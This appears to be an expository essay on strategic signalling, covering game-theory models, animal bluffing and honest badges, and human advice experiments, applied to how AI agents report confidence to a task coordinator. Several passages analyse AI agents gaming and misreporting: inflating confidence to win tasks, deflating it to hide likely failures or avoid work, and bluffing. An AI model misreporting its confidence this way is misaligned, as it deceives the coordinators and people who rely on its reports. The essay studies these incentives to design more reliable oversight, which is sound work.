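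When there are more than two possible states, a light penalty can also favour more extreme claims, because misusing one produces a larger measurable error. Guo and Shmaya mention the rental site Airbnb, whose "superhosts" must cancel less than 1% of bookings. If the same superhost cancels on two guests, the guests have good reason to doubt the label.

### Two senders with opposed interests

Suppose two agents review an answer and both know exactly how good it is. One gains if the coordinator accepts the answer, and the other gains if the coordinator rejects it. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses this kind of contest when each side incurs a penalty that grows with the size of its misreport.

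When reports carry no penalty, there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which reports are uninformative and the coordinator ignores them. That equilibrium is impossible here. If the coordinator ignored both reviewers, each would tell the truth to avoid the penalty, and the coordinator would then do better to listen.

Complete honesty is impossible too. Suppose both reviewers are normally truthful, and the first reports that an answer is just above the standard for acceptance while the second reports that it is just below. If the coordinator accepts in such cases, the first reviewer can misreport an answer that narrowly fails and get it accepted, with almost no penalty. If the coordinator rejects, the second reviewer can misreport an answer that narrowly passes and get it rejected.

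Vaccari shows that the coordinator always decides correctly in some equilibria, but these rest on implausible reactions to unexpected reports. In the more robust equilibria, each reviewer tells the exact truth with some probability and exaggerates otherwise. If both reports recommend the same decision, the coordinator learns exactly how good the answer is. If they conflict and the reviewers are evenly matched, the coordinator follows the more extreme report. Both reviewers are always truthful about answers that are very good or very bad, because the penalty for a lie large enough to change the decision would exceed any gain from it.

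The model therefore predicts exaggeration mainly in close cases. It assumes that both senders know the truth, but language models reviewing an answer often don't. It also assumes the scale is long enough for senders to exaggerate as much as they want, but a scale from 0 to 100% may be too short.

### Agents that differ in how much they inflate

In Kartik's model, all agents with the same chance give the same report. The coordinator's task is harder if some agents are readier to inflate than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write an agent's report as

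x = η + mβγ.

Here η is the report the agent would give if nothing depended on it. The other term is the amount by which the agent inflates the report, the product of the stakes m, the weight β that the coordinator places on reports, and the agent's readiness to game them, γ. The coordinator can subtract this inflation if γ is the same for every agent, but if γ varies, a high report may come from a capable agent or from one more willing to game its reports, as in case (b) of the earlier example with three agents.

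The next table uses Frankel and Kartik's simplest case, in which m is 1 and η and γ vary equally and independently. The coordinator has already subtracted the average inflation. The table shows its error relative to the error it would make if it ignored the reports.

| Weight on reports (β) | Share of variation in reports that comes from η | Coordinator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
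| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A weight of 1 on the reports would be right if nobody gamed them, but once agents respond to that weight, the coordinator does no better than if it had ignored the reports. A coordinator that keeps re-estimating the weight from new data can settle at 0.68, where re-estimating gives 0.68 again. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because moving slightly below 0.68 makes almost no difference to how well the coordinator uses the reports it gets, but weakens the incentive to inflate them and so makes them more informative. The coordinator has to commit to 0.59, because re-estimating from the data it then collects would give a weight of 0.74.

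In the companion paper *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik find that higher stakes make actions more informative about who is good at gaming and less informative about the quality observers want to measure. Showing the actions to more observers can also make the actions less useful to the existing observers. By the same logic, a confidence score that was informative when it was only logged could become less informative once a router starts to use it.

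A natural experiment in Brazil produced the opposite result. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between high- and low-income students widened when the stakes were high, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for the test. Yet the scores became more informative about how students later did at college. Gaming does less harm when those who are better at it also tend to have more of the ability the receiver cares about. That may be true of studying for an exam, but there is less reason to expect it of agents overstating their confidence.

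### Reputation for honesty

A false report may also harm the sender later, through lost trust. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel analysed a receiver that doesn't know whether the sender's interests match or oppose its own. According to Kartik and colleagues' summary, a sender with opposed interests reports truthfully in the early rounds to build credibility, then exploits it in the late ones.

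Suppose that lies are always discovered, that lying now gains the sender g, and that the trust it would lose is worth V. The sender tells the truth as long as V exceeds g. V shrinks as the end of the relationship approaches, and g jumps when a task is unusually valuable. A long honest record on small tasks is therefore weak evidence that the sender will report honestly on a large one.

A false confidence report is harder to expose. Suppose honest agents report 0.9 only when their chance of success is 0.9, while dishonest agents also report 0.9 when their chance is 0.5. A coordinator that is 90% sure an agent is honest gives it a task on which it reported 0.9. The coordinator's confidence in the agent's honesty drops to 64% if the agent fails and rises to 94% if it succeeds. A dishonest agent that reports 0.9 on an even chance therefore improves its reputation half the time. In Roland Bénabou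 and Guy Laroque's model, senders have imperfect information, and dishonest senders can manipulate receivers through misleading announcements.

Reputation can still keep a sender honest. Kartik and colleagues cite a result by Wojciech Olszewski about a sender that cares both about the receiver's action and about looking honest. If the sender cares sufficiently more about looking honest, truthful reporting is the only equilibrium, provided the receiver gets some independent evidence about what the sender knew.

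Doubt about the sender's motives also affects which reports are believable. In a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, the sender may be biased upward or not biased at all, and the receiver can't tell which. When the possible bias is small, there is an equilibrium in which the sender's reports reveal low states exactly but lump high states together. Low reports are credible because a sender with an upward bias has no interest in making a good prospect look bad. The same reasoning applies to an agent's report of low confidence only if the agent wants the work.

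### Reputation for being well informed

An adviser may care more about looking knowledgeable than about looking honest. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006) found that such advisers can credibly convey only part of what they know.

Suppose that 80% of answers to a type of question are right, and everyone knows this. A reviewing agent checks one answer. A good reviewer's check is correct 90% of the time and a poor reviewer's only 50%. The agent doesn't know which kind it is and considers the two equally likely, so it expects its check to be correct 70% of the time. If the check indicates that the answer is wrong, the answer still has a 63% chance of being right. If the check indicates that the answer is right, that chance is 90%.

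Now suppose the receiver takes reports literally and later learns whether the answer was right. Its estimate of the probability that the reviewer is good rises from 50% to 64% if the reviewer's check matched the truth, and falls to 17% if it didn't. A reviewer whose check came out "wrong" knows that the answer is still probably right. Reporting 0.63 would reveal the result of its check and leave it with an expected reputation of 34%, while reporting 0.90 would give it 47%. It therefore reports 0.90 whatever its check shows, and a receiver that understands this learns nothing from the report.

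If only 20% of answers were right, the same reasoning would lead every reviewer to report 0.10, including those whose evidence justified 0.37. The theory therefore predicts that reviewers will pool on the common view, so those with unexpectedly good news will understate their confidence. This holds only if the common view is stronger than the reviewer's own evidence. If 60% of answers were right, an unfavourable check would lower the chance to 0.39, and the reviewer would do better to reveal that result. The incentive can also reverse in a forecasting contest that only the best entrant wins, because agreeing with everyone else makes it hard to stand out.

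Senders may shade their reports toward the expected answer for other reasons. Kartik contrasts his results with a model by Douglas Bernheim and Sergei Severinov in which senders want to appear closer to the centre, so those at the low end inflate their reports and those at the high end deflate them. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an agent knows the merits of several projects and mostly shares the principal's preferences, but ignores the value to her of choosing none of them. The agent favours projects that look better to her when it recommends them, even when both would prefer another. An AI agent might likewise play down an unusual solution it believes in if it expects the coordinator to respond by sending the whole problem to a person.

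### When an agent does not want the task

An agent may lose more by failing at a task than it gains by getting it. If it gains 1 by getting the task and loses D by failing, an agent with chance t of succeeding wants the task only if its expected loss, (1 − t)D, is less than 1, so t must be above 1 − 1/D. The coordinator wants to assign the task to an agent whenever t is at least 0.6, and otherwise gives it to a person.

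| Cost of a failure (D) | Agent wants the task if its chance is above | Who misreports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | agents between 0.50 and 0.60 inflate |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | nobody |
| 4 | 0.75 | agents between 0.60 and 0.75 deflate |

The agent's payoffs differ between rows only in the penalty for failure. As that penalty rises, the agent at first overstates its confidence less, then begins to understate it, so a harsher response to failure doesn't always make reports more honest. Kartik's penalty doesn't cause understatement because it depends on the gap between the report and the truth, so an agent that truthfully reports 0.65 and then fails incurs no penalty.

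Agents have another reason to deflate their confidence reports if the coordinator sees results only for the tasks it assigns. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) includes this condition in its model of delegation, where an agent can hide a likely failure by reporting low confidence so that the coordinator rejects it.

Finally, an agent may have a reason to avoid work. An operator that pays for computing time but receives a flat fee could gain if its agent avoids hard tasks, and so could an agent instructed to save its budget. Kartik and colleagues describe upward bias as a conventional assumption, and the same mathematics applies to a downward bias. With a downward bias of 0.04 and k = 0.4, most agents report about 0.1 too little, and those with chances below about 0.115 all report zero. The receiver can now identify the strongest agents exactly but cannot tell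 the weakest apart.

The coordinator can correct such reports only if it knows which agents want the work. If half the agents report 0.1 too much and half report 0.1 too little, average inflation is zero and the pooled record may look well calibrated. But a report of 0.7 comes from an agent at either 0.6 or 0.8, and no single correction applied to all agents can be right for both.

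## Evidence from animal signals

Many animals learn something true about a rival or a possible mate from its colours, calls or displays, even though no coordinator penalises false signals. If a sign of strength wins fights and mates, weak animals would gain by sending it too, and once enough did, receivers would do better to ignore it. Biologists have proposed several explanations for why signals often stay informative anyway, but they have also found animals that bluff successfully.

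### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's train are reliable because they make survival harder. A male that survives with this burden must be of good quality, and a low-quality male couldn't sustain the same display. Zahavi called the burden a handicap and later extended the idea to all animal signals, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

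*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how Zahavi's idea became the leading explanation of honest signals. Many biologists rejected it at first. In 1990, Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males differ in quality and each male "chooses" how large a display to grow. A given increase in the display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Higher-quality males therefore grow larger displays, so females can infer a male's quality from his display. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most biologists agreed.

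Penn and Számadó argue that displays in the model are honest because males differ in how much a larger display harms their survival, not because the displays are wasteful. Each male grows the display that best balances mating success against survival, and a strong male's is larger because each increase in size reduces his chance of survival less. If the reduction were the same for every male, display size would not distinguish strong males from weak ones.

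Measurements of animals don't fit the handicap principle well either. The peacock's train doesn't hinder the bird's movement, and males with longer trains take off faster. Young birds' begging calls use much less energy than biologists often assumed. But most textbooks on animal behaviour still teach the principle. Szabolcs Számadó, its most persistent critic here, also co-authored the theoretical result and the experiment described next.

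### Why an honest signal can be free

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that honesty depends on how a sender's payoff changes when it switches signals, not on how much an honest sender gives up to signal. Cheating has to leave a weak sender worse off, and the honest signal has to leave a strong sender better off.

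The payoffs below, in Hungarian forints, come from an experiment described in the next part. A sender is either strong or weak and sends either a high or a low signal. The receiver awards 1,200 forints for a high signal and nothing for a low one.

| Sender | Payoff from the low signal | Payoff from the high signal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | −300 |
| Strong, pays 100 for the high signal | 100 | 1,100 |
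| Strong, sends the high signal free | 200 | 1,200 |
| Strong, earns 100 for the high signal | 300 | 1,300 |
| Strong, sends the high signal free but would earn 1,500 for the low one | 1,500 | 1,200 |

A weak sender loses 1,500 by switching to the high signal and gains only 1,200. In the next three rows, a strong sender loses only 200 by switching, so it sends the high signal whether the signal itself is worth -100, 0 or 100 to it. In the last row, a strong sender also loses 1,500 by switching. Both kinds of sender then prefer the low signal, so the receiver learns nothing.

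The general result concerns signals that vary continuously. Let z be the amount of some resource that the sender gets and B(z) its benefit from that amount. Let ẑ be the amount that the receiver would give if it knew the sender's quality q. The sender usually wants more than ẑ. Számadó and colleagues look for a trade-off T which, when added to B, makes ẑ the sender's best choice too. Near ẑ, every such trade-off has the form

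T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)·(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)·(z − ẑ)² + …

B′(ẑ) is the rate at which the sender would gain by getting slightly more than ẑ, and the term containing it cancels that gain. The next term, with ε above zero, makes any departure from ẑ a loss. D(q) is the amount an honest sender loses or gains. It can have either sign or be zero, because it does not affect whether the sender would benefit from departing from ẑ. A similar result holds when costs and benefits are multiplied, as with survival and mating success, although the terms then depend on one another.

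Honest signals in Grafen's model harm the males that send them because of two further assumptions. Larger signals always do more harm, and the weakest males send no signal and so suffer none. Every other male must therefore suffer some harm.

A payment that falls steadily as the report rises can remove the incentive to exaggerate slightly, which Kartik's penalty leaves in place because it barely rises near the truth. For example, the earlier agent, which wants the receiver to overrate it by b = 0.04, could be paid 0.08 × (1 − m) for a report of m. If its chance of success is 0.70 and the receiver takes reports literally, it gets 0.0224 for reporting 0.70, after subtracting its loss from the receiver's action, but only 0.0124 for reporting 0.60 or 0.80. With this payment, every agent does best by reporting its exact chance, and is paid for doing so unless it is certain to succeed.

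This scheme works only if the coordinator knows b, and only because agents with different chances want different actions. If agents want only the job, a high report is worth the same to all of them, so a uniform charge deters either everyone or no one. The charge then has to be heavier for weak agents than for strong ones, as in the forint table.

Számadó and colleagues point out that they assume an honest equilibrium in their model and don't explain how a population would reach one. The population may instead settle on only partly honest signals.

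### A test with people

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer formed groups with two senders and two receivers. It made half of all senders strong and half weak, and only the sender knew their own type. The sender chose between two meaningless symbols, such as "[]" and "<>", whose prices depended on the sender's type. The receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender the prize. The receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a strong sender or refusing it to a weak one. Everyone then learned the sender's type, and the computer reassigned the roles. Each game lasted 20 rounds.

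The game had nine versions, which combined three prices for a strong sender's high signal with three trade-offs. A strong sender paid 100 forints to send the high signal, sent it free, or earned 100 forints for it. Switching to the high signal cost nothing extra, cost both types 1,500 forints, or cost weak senders 1,500 and strong senders 200. The handicap principle predicts honesty whenever strong senders pay for the high signal, while trade-off theory predicts it whenever switching costs weak senders more than strong ones.

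| Versions of the game | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs nothing | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| Switching costs both types 1,500 | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| Switching costs the weak 1,500 and the strong 200 | 71.0% | 58.1% |
| Strong senders pay 100 | 60.3% | 51.5% |
| Strong senders signal free | 57.0% | 52.7% |
| Strong senders earn 100 | 59.4% | 54.8% |

Guessing would give 50% in either column. The trade-off had a large effect on honesty, while the price that strong senders paid had no statistically significant effect. Honesty was highest when strong senders earned money from the high signal and switching was more expensive for weak senders.

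Still, 58% is a modest success rate for receivers. In the versions with the unequal trade-off, they would have been right 71% of the time if they had trusted every signal. The senders' errors were mostly strong senders sending the low signal, not weak senders bluffing. By the last rounds, over 90% of weak senders sent the low signal, but only about 65% of strong senders sent the high one. Participants also switched roles throughout, which may have made them more honest than permanent senders would have been.

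When switching cost nothing, individual groups seem to have developed their own small conventions. Strong senders favoured one symbol in half of the groups and the other in the rest. However, the researchers chose which symbol counted as "high" in each group after seeing the choices, which would make even random choices look somewhat like a convention. These conventions did not help receivers decide better than chance.

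In *Why not lie*, pairs of blue jays played a signalling game in which the experimenters varied the cost of the signal. When the two birds shared an interest, the sender was honest whatever the signal cost. When their interests conflicted, senders often deceived at low cost and did so far less at high cost. This appears to support the view that signal costs keep senders honest. But raising the cost of a signal also raises the cost of lying with it, so trade-off theory predicts less lying too, provided that the increase deters liars more than it deters honest senders.

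### Signals that weak animals can't or don't copy

Some signals depend physically on the quality they show. Larger frogs typically have deeper calls, so a small frog can't easily sound like a large one. The biologist John Maynard Smith called such signals indices. They don't need a penalty for lying to keep them honest, because they are hard to fake.

Weak animals can produce other signals but lose more than they gain by doing so, as with the high signal in the experiment. For example, a male in poor condition could grow a larger ornament by diverting enough resources to it, but the harm to his survival would outweigh the benefit of extra matings.

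A third kind of signal, such as a badge, is arbitrary and takes little effort to produce. A weak animal could wear the same badge as a strong one, so the badge's reliability has to come from how others treat the wearer. Badges are the closest match to a confidence report, and the best-studied example is the facial markings of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*.

### Wasps that test a rival's badge

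Several queens of the paper wasp *P. dominulus* often start a nest together and fight over rank, which largely determines who reproduces. Many have black spots on their yellow faces. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale found in 2004 that queens with more and wavier spots were larger and ranked higher. Milius reported in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* that Tibbetts and Dale then painted some wasps' faces to show more or fewer broken spots. Unaltered wasps fought these wasps for an unusually long time. Paint that left the pattern unchanged had no such effect.

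That experiment left it unclear how a wasp could know that a stranger's face was false. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, therefore changed faces and behaviour separately. They painted some queens to look like the top quarter of the population and treated some with a hormone substitute that makes wasps more dominant. Each queen then met an untreated stranger of similar size for two hours. They staged 81 such meetings, about 20 for each combination of treatments.

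| Face | Behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | little aggression, stable ranks |
| Stronger | Unchanged | more aggression from the rival, unstable ranks |
| Unchanged | More dominant | rivals less likely to submit, rank often left unsettled |
| Stronger | More dominant | little aggression, stable ranks |

The bottom row rules out a simple dislike of painted or strong-looking faces. A wasp with a stronger-looking face suffered only if it didn't behave like a strong wasp. A wasp that behaved more dominantly than its face suggested also had trouble, which gives wasps a reason not to understate their strength.

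Wasps can punish bluffers in this way out of self-interest. A wasp that meets a strong-looking but weak-acting rival may be able to outrank it, so it gains by continuing to fight, and the harm to the bluffer is a by-product. However, wasps challenge a rival only when enough is at stake. In contests over something of little value, they go by the rival's facial badge, so a false badge can work.

Studies in Europe have mostly failed to find the signal. Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, followed wild nests in southern Spain for a season. Queens' facial patterns did not predict their number of offspring (252 queens in 38 shared nests), their rank (97 queens) or their survival (118 queens). Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population*, offered queens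 food guarded by odourless wasp lures with different faces, and the queens did not respond to the difference.

Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, suggest that badges may matter less where faces differ less. Among the six populations they compared, wasps in Italy had the least broken patterns. More than half of the wasps in Italy and Spain have identical plain yellow faces. In Spain, fewer than one in ten shared nests has two or more queens with any black on their faces, so a wasp there can seldom use faces to compare her rivals. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive. Green and colleagues note that even the American laboratory results vary between studies and years, and that short staged fights may not resemble competition in the wild. The evidence that wasps police their badges is therefore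 good for some American populations in the laboratory and weak elsewhere.

### Bluffs that work

The mantis shrimp *Gonodactylus bredini* lives in cavities on the sea floor and fights to keep them. When an intruder approaches, the resident may threaten it by spreading its striking limbs, which can knock a crab senseless. Just after moulting, however, the shrimp's new shell is too soft to strike with, and an opponent could easily kill it. Roy Caldwell and Rick Steger first observed that mantis shrimps still make threats in this state. Eldridge Adams, working under Caldwell in Panama, watched hundreds of confrontations and, according to the University of Rochester, found that the animals rely on threats most when they are weakest, and that the threats often drive intruders away.

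An intruder can't tell whether a threat is a bluff without risking a fight. Suppose it gains 1 by winning the cavity and loses 4 by attacking a resident at full strength. Attacking is then better than retreating only if more than 80% of threats are bluffs. Few residents have just moulted at any one time, so the intruder does better to retreat. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons showed in a mathematical model that such a system can be stable when both the strongest and the weakest animals threaten.

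If confidence reports followed the same pattern, agents whose true chances were 95% or 20% would all report 95%, while those in between would report accurately.

A male fiddler crab has one very large claw, which he waves at females and uses against rivals. If he loses it, he grows another that is about as long but lighter and weaker, which lets him bluff. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that up to 44% of males in some populations of one species had regrown claws, and that rivals didn't seem to recognise the difference. A large minority of claws can be misleading without other crabs ignoring claw size, because it is still informative about most males.

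In both species, the animals' physical condition limits how much they bluff. A mantis shrimp is soft only after a moult, and a crab has a regrown claw only if it has lost one. A language model can overstate its confidence on every task, so these cases don't show that bluffing among AI agents would be similarly limited.

### A stable share of bluff

Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger described in 2013 how incentives alone can keep the rate of bluffing steady. In a simple version of their model, every agent wants a task that is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and a third of the agents are strong. Claiming to be strong barely lowers a strong agent's payoff but lowers a weak agent's by 0.6. A coordinator wants to accept strong agents and refuse weak ones, and accepting a weak agent is as bad for it as refusing a strong one.

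If no weak agent claimed to be strong, the coordinator would accept every claim, and a weak agent could gain 0.4 by bluffing. If all weak agents bluffed, two claims in three would be false, and the coordinator would refuse them all. The equilibrium is for half of the weak agents to bluff. Half of all claims are then true, so the coordinator does equally well by accepting or refusing. If it accepts 60% of claims, a weak agent that bluffs gains 0.6 on average and loses 0.6, so it would do equally well by staying silent.

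| Cost of a bluff to a weak agent | Weak agents that bluff | Claims the coordinator accepts | Coordinator's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 90% | 67% |
| More than 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the penalty for a bluff from 0.2 to 0.9 does not reduce bluffing, because the coordinator then accepts more claims, which makes bluffing attractive again. Bluffing stops only when the penalty exceeds the value of the task. In this simple version, the coordinator also gains nothing from the partly honest claims, since it would be right just as often, 67% of the time, if it refused everyone. The strong agents benefit because they get the task more often. The claims would be useful to a coordinator that could check them easily, because all the silent agents are weak and it would need to check only the others.

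Zollman and colleagues found that under a standard model of evolution, a population close to this mixture stays close to it. Such signals can also burden the sender much less than fully honest ones, so they may explain what biologists observe at least as well. Some experimental support comes from a 2020 study by Hannah Rubin and others, described by Számadó and colleagues, in which partly informative signals emerged between human participants whose interests conflicted.

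### What carries over to confidence reports

An agent can type "95%" as easily as "55%", whatever its ability. The number is therefore not an index, and producing it takes a weak agent no more effort than a strong one. Requiring extra computing time before a high report would not help if the requirement burdens every agent equally. Expecting it to help would repeat the mistake that Penn and Számadó attribute to the handicap principle.

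The difference can come from what happens after the report. In the earlier example, an agent gains 1 by getting a task and loses 2.5 if it fails. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success expects to lose 0.25 through failure, while one with a 0.5 chance expects to lose 1.25, so only the first gains by sending the same high report. But the penalty doesn't rank the agents above the threshold of 0.6, because they all still expect to gain from getting the task.

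A coordinator may also be able to replace the report with something closer to an index. For example, if an agent has to submit code that passes tests it hasn't seen, a weak agent will find it hard to fake success. A written assurance that the agent has tested its code would still be a report. Replacing the report is possible only when checking part of the work takes much less effort than doing all of it.

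The wasps in Tibbetts and Izzo's experiment punished rivals with false badges within a single two-hour meeting, even though they were strangers, so retaliation did not depend on recognising a bluffer later. It was possible because a rival's behaviour revealed its strength during the contest and the bluffer could not escape the consequences. A coordinator can copy the first condition by giving an unfamiliar agent a short test before trusting its report on a large task, which is a simple form of the audits that some agent systems use. Rival agents could also do the testing, but they would need to gain from exposing false reports and not from challenging true ones.

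If a false report is discovered only after the task, punishment depends on the agent keeping the same identity. A wasp keeps the same face throughout its adult life and suffers any injuries itself. But an operator can close an agent's account after a series of failures and open another under a new name, so the penalty no longer reaches anyone who gained from the false reports. Charging a deposit before the task begins would avoid this problem, since the operator would lose the money for a false report whatever name the agent used next.

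An animal doesn't need to understand why a signal benefits it, because selection over many generations favours signals that bring a benefit. The same happens in robots whose control programs evolve. Similarly, if developers repeatedly tune a language model based on whether a coordinator picks it, the model could come to overstate its confidence without reasoning about rivals.

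## Evidence from people who compete with confidence

Unlike a wasp's facial markings, which are fixed for life, a person's stated confidence can change from one sentence to the next. Experiments with people can therefore show how it changes when a rival appears, a client leaves or an error comes to light.

### Advisers who sell their advice

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports three studies in which advisers tried to sell advice. In one, advisers competed for customers, and in another, the researchers paired advisers with customers. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. Competition had the same effect in the third study, where some advisers were better than others.

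*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a post on the blog Crossing Wall Street, describes a market in which customers had to guess weights and could buy advice. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This trend disappeared when customers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice. In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

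Not all of this overconfidence is strategic. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) point out that advisers, like everyone else, tend to overrate the accuracy of their own estimates, and that some may also exaggerate knowingly because they expect to benefit. Ordinary overconfidence should be much the same with or without a rival, so the escalation is more likely a response to the market. That response need not be deliberate, since an adviser could repeat whatever sold well in the last round.

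### Exaggerating to win back a client

Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, studied how an adviser's confidence depends on whether the client has chosen that adviser. A coin is hidden in a black or a white urn, and the client begins each trial by choosing one of two advisers. Both advisers then see a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares is the probability that the coin is in the black urn. Each adviser recommends an urn and reports a confidence from 1 to 5. The client opens the urn that the chosen adviser recommended, everyone sees the result, and the client chooses an adviser for the next trial.

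Participants played one adviser, while a computer played the rival adviser and the client. Of these participants, 58 took part online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a brain scanner. Another 48 people played in 16 groups of three, with a person in every role.

Advisers claimed much more confidence than the grid justified, with an effect size of 1.56 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They exaggerated slightly more when the client had chosen the rival than when the client had chosen them (d = 0.28). They exaggerated most when the client ignored them even though they had recently done better than the rival. The groups of three showed the same pattern, and *Blend in or stand out* reports a replication with a similar task. Even when advisers lowered their confidence, they were still overconfident on average.

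The computer client's rule explains why exaggerating helps an adviser who is behind. A correct recommendation scores 5 plus the stated confidence, and a wrong one scores 6 minus the stated confidence. The client multiplies each adviser's influence by the square of their score, then follows whoever has more influence. Suppose the grid is 55% black and the rival recommends black with a confidence of 1, about right for such weak evidence. The adviser who is behind also recommends black.

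| Adviser's influence, then rival's | Adviser's confidence | If black is right (55%) | If black is wrong (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 1 | ignored | ignored |
| 4, 6 | 5 | chosen | ignored |
| 6, 4 | 1 | chosen | chosen |
| 6, 4 | 5 | chosen | ignored |

Over many trials the rule favours calibrated advisers, because a single miss at confidence 5 undoes more than three successes. But the client follows only the leader, so a trailing adviser must exaggerate to have any chance of being chosen next, while the leader can only lose by exaggerating.

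People behaved this way even without a financial incentive to be chosen. The online participants earned a bonus if the client chose them often enough, but the groups of three received fixed pay.

About a third of the participants did the opposite and sounded more confident when the client had chosen them. People who were more afraid of negative evaluation were somewhat more likely to do this (a correlation of 0.25 among 69 participants). So a coordinator couldn't correct reports simply by assuming that agents exaggerate more when they have lost work.

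### When errors come to light

Hertz and colleagues took their theory of advice from earlier work that assumes clients turn against advisers who are confident and wrong. In support, they cite a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and others, which found that a witness's credibility depended more on calibration than on confidence. Deliberately revealing a person's overconfidence reduced its social benefits.

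Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, found a much smaller penalty for overconfidence. Earlier studies had shown that confident people gain status in groups whether or not their ability justifies it, but the other group members in those studies were unlikely to discover anyone's true ability. In the three studies in this paper, the others did learn how good the overconfident members were. They did not react negatively and still viewed these members positively, so the benefits of overconfidence outweighed any loss of status.

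The results probably differ because the audiences were judging different things. Someone deciding whether to believe a witness needs to know how reliable the witness's statements are, and a confident error is evidence that they are less reliable. Status in a group can also depend on a person's manner, which a poor score doesn't change. Van Zant (2021) notes that many researchers have blamed how common overconfident advice is on advice seekers who fail to hold advisers to account. Radzevick and Moore's customers did take errors into account, but not enough to cancel the advantage of sounding sure.

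If this explanation is right, letting a coordinator see an agent's failures will discourage inflated confidence only if the coordinator gives those failures enough weight when it assigns the next task.

### Partners who settle on a common scale

When two people want the same joint answer, they have less reason to exaggerate, but they still need to know what the other means by "fairly sure". *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) describes how pairs deal with this. In an experiment by Dan Bang and colleagues (2017), each participant answered alone, then saw the partner's answer and confidence rating before the pair made a joint decision. Bang and colleagues proposed that partners bring their levels of confidence into line, a strategy called confidence matching. Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues had earlier found that the words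 partners used for confidence converged over time, and that pairs whose language aligned more closely gained more accuracy by working together.

Partners adjust their confidence scales to each other, which is fairly direct evidence that the scales are conventions. But two people can report high confidence equally often and still mean different things by it. When they say "very sure", one partner might be right 95% of the time and the other 70%.

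For example, suppose half of each person's cases are clear and half are unclear, independently of their partner's. The pair follows whoever is more confident and tosses a coin if they are equally confident. After matching, both report high confidence in clear cases and low confidence in unclear ones.

| Partners' accuracy in clear and unclear cases | Joint accuracy before matching | Joint accuracy after matching |
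|---|---|---|
| Both 95% and 75%, but one always sounds surer | 85% | 90% |
| One 95% and 75%, the other 70% and 50%, both literally truthful | 85% | 77.5% |

Matching helps the equally skilled pair because the quieter partner now decides the answer when only that partner has a clear case. In the unequal pair, the stronger partner is more reliable even in unclear cases, so the pair should always follow that partner. After matching, the pair follows the weaker partner whenever only the weaker one reports high confidence. If the gap between clear and unclear cases stays at 20 points, a matched pair does better than its stronger member alone only when the weaker member is right more than 75% of the time.

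A coordinator would cause the same problem if it rescaled every agent's reports to have the same average. This would remove differences in how much agents overstate their confidence, but also real differences in ability.

Matching can also leave both partners too confident. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which decision-making errors increased more in overconfident pairs than in well-calibrated or underconfident ones.

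### More honest than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model of costless reports. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9 after reading the sender's message. As in the model, the sender wanted the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount. The main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles. No two people played together more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

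The table compares the correlations that Cai and Wang observed with those in the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Gap | State and message, predicted | Observed | State and action, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
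| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the gap grew, as the theory predicts. But at every gap above 0.5 they were more informative than predicted, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. At a gap of 4, messages should have carried no information, but the true state averaged 3.25 when the message was "5", compared with 5 overall.

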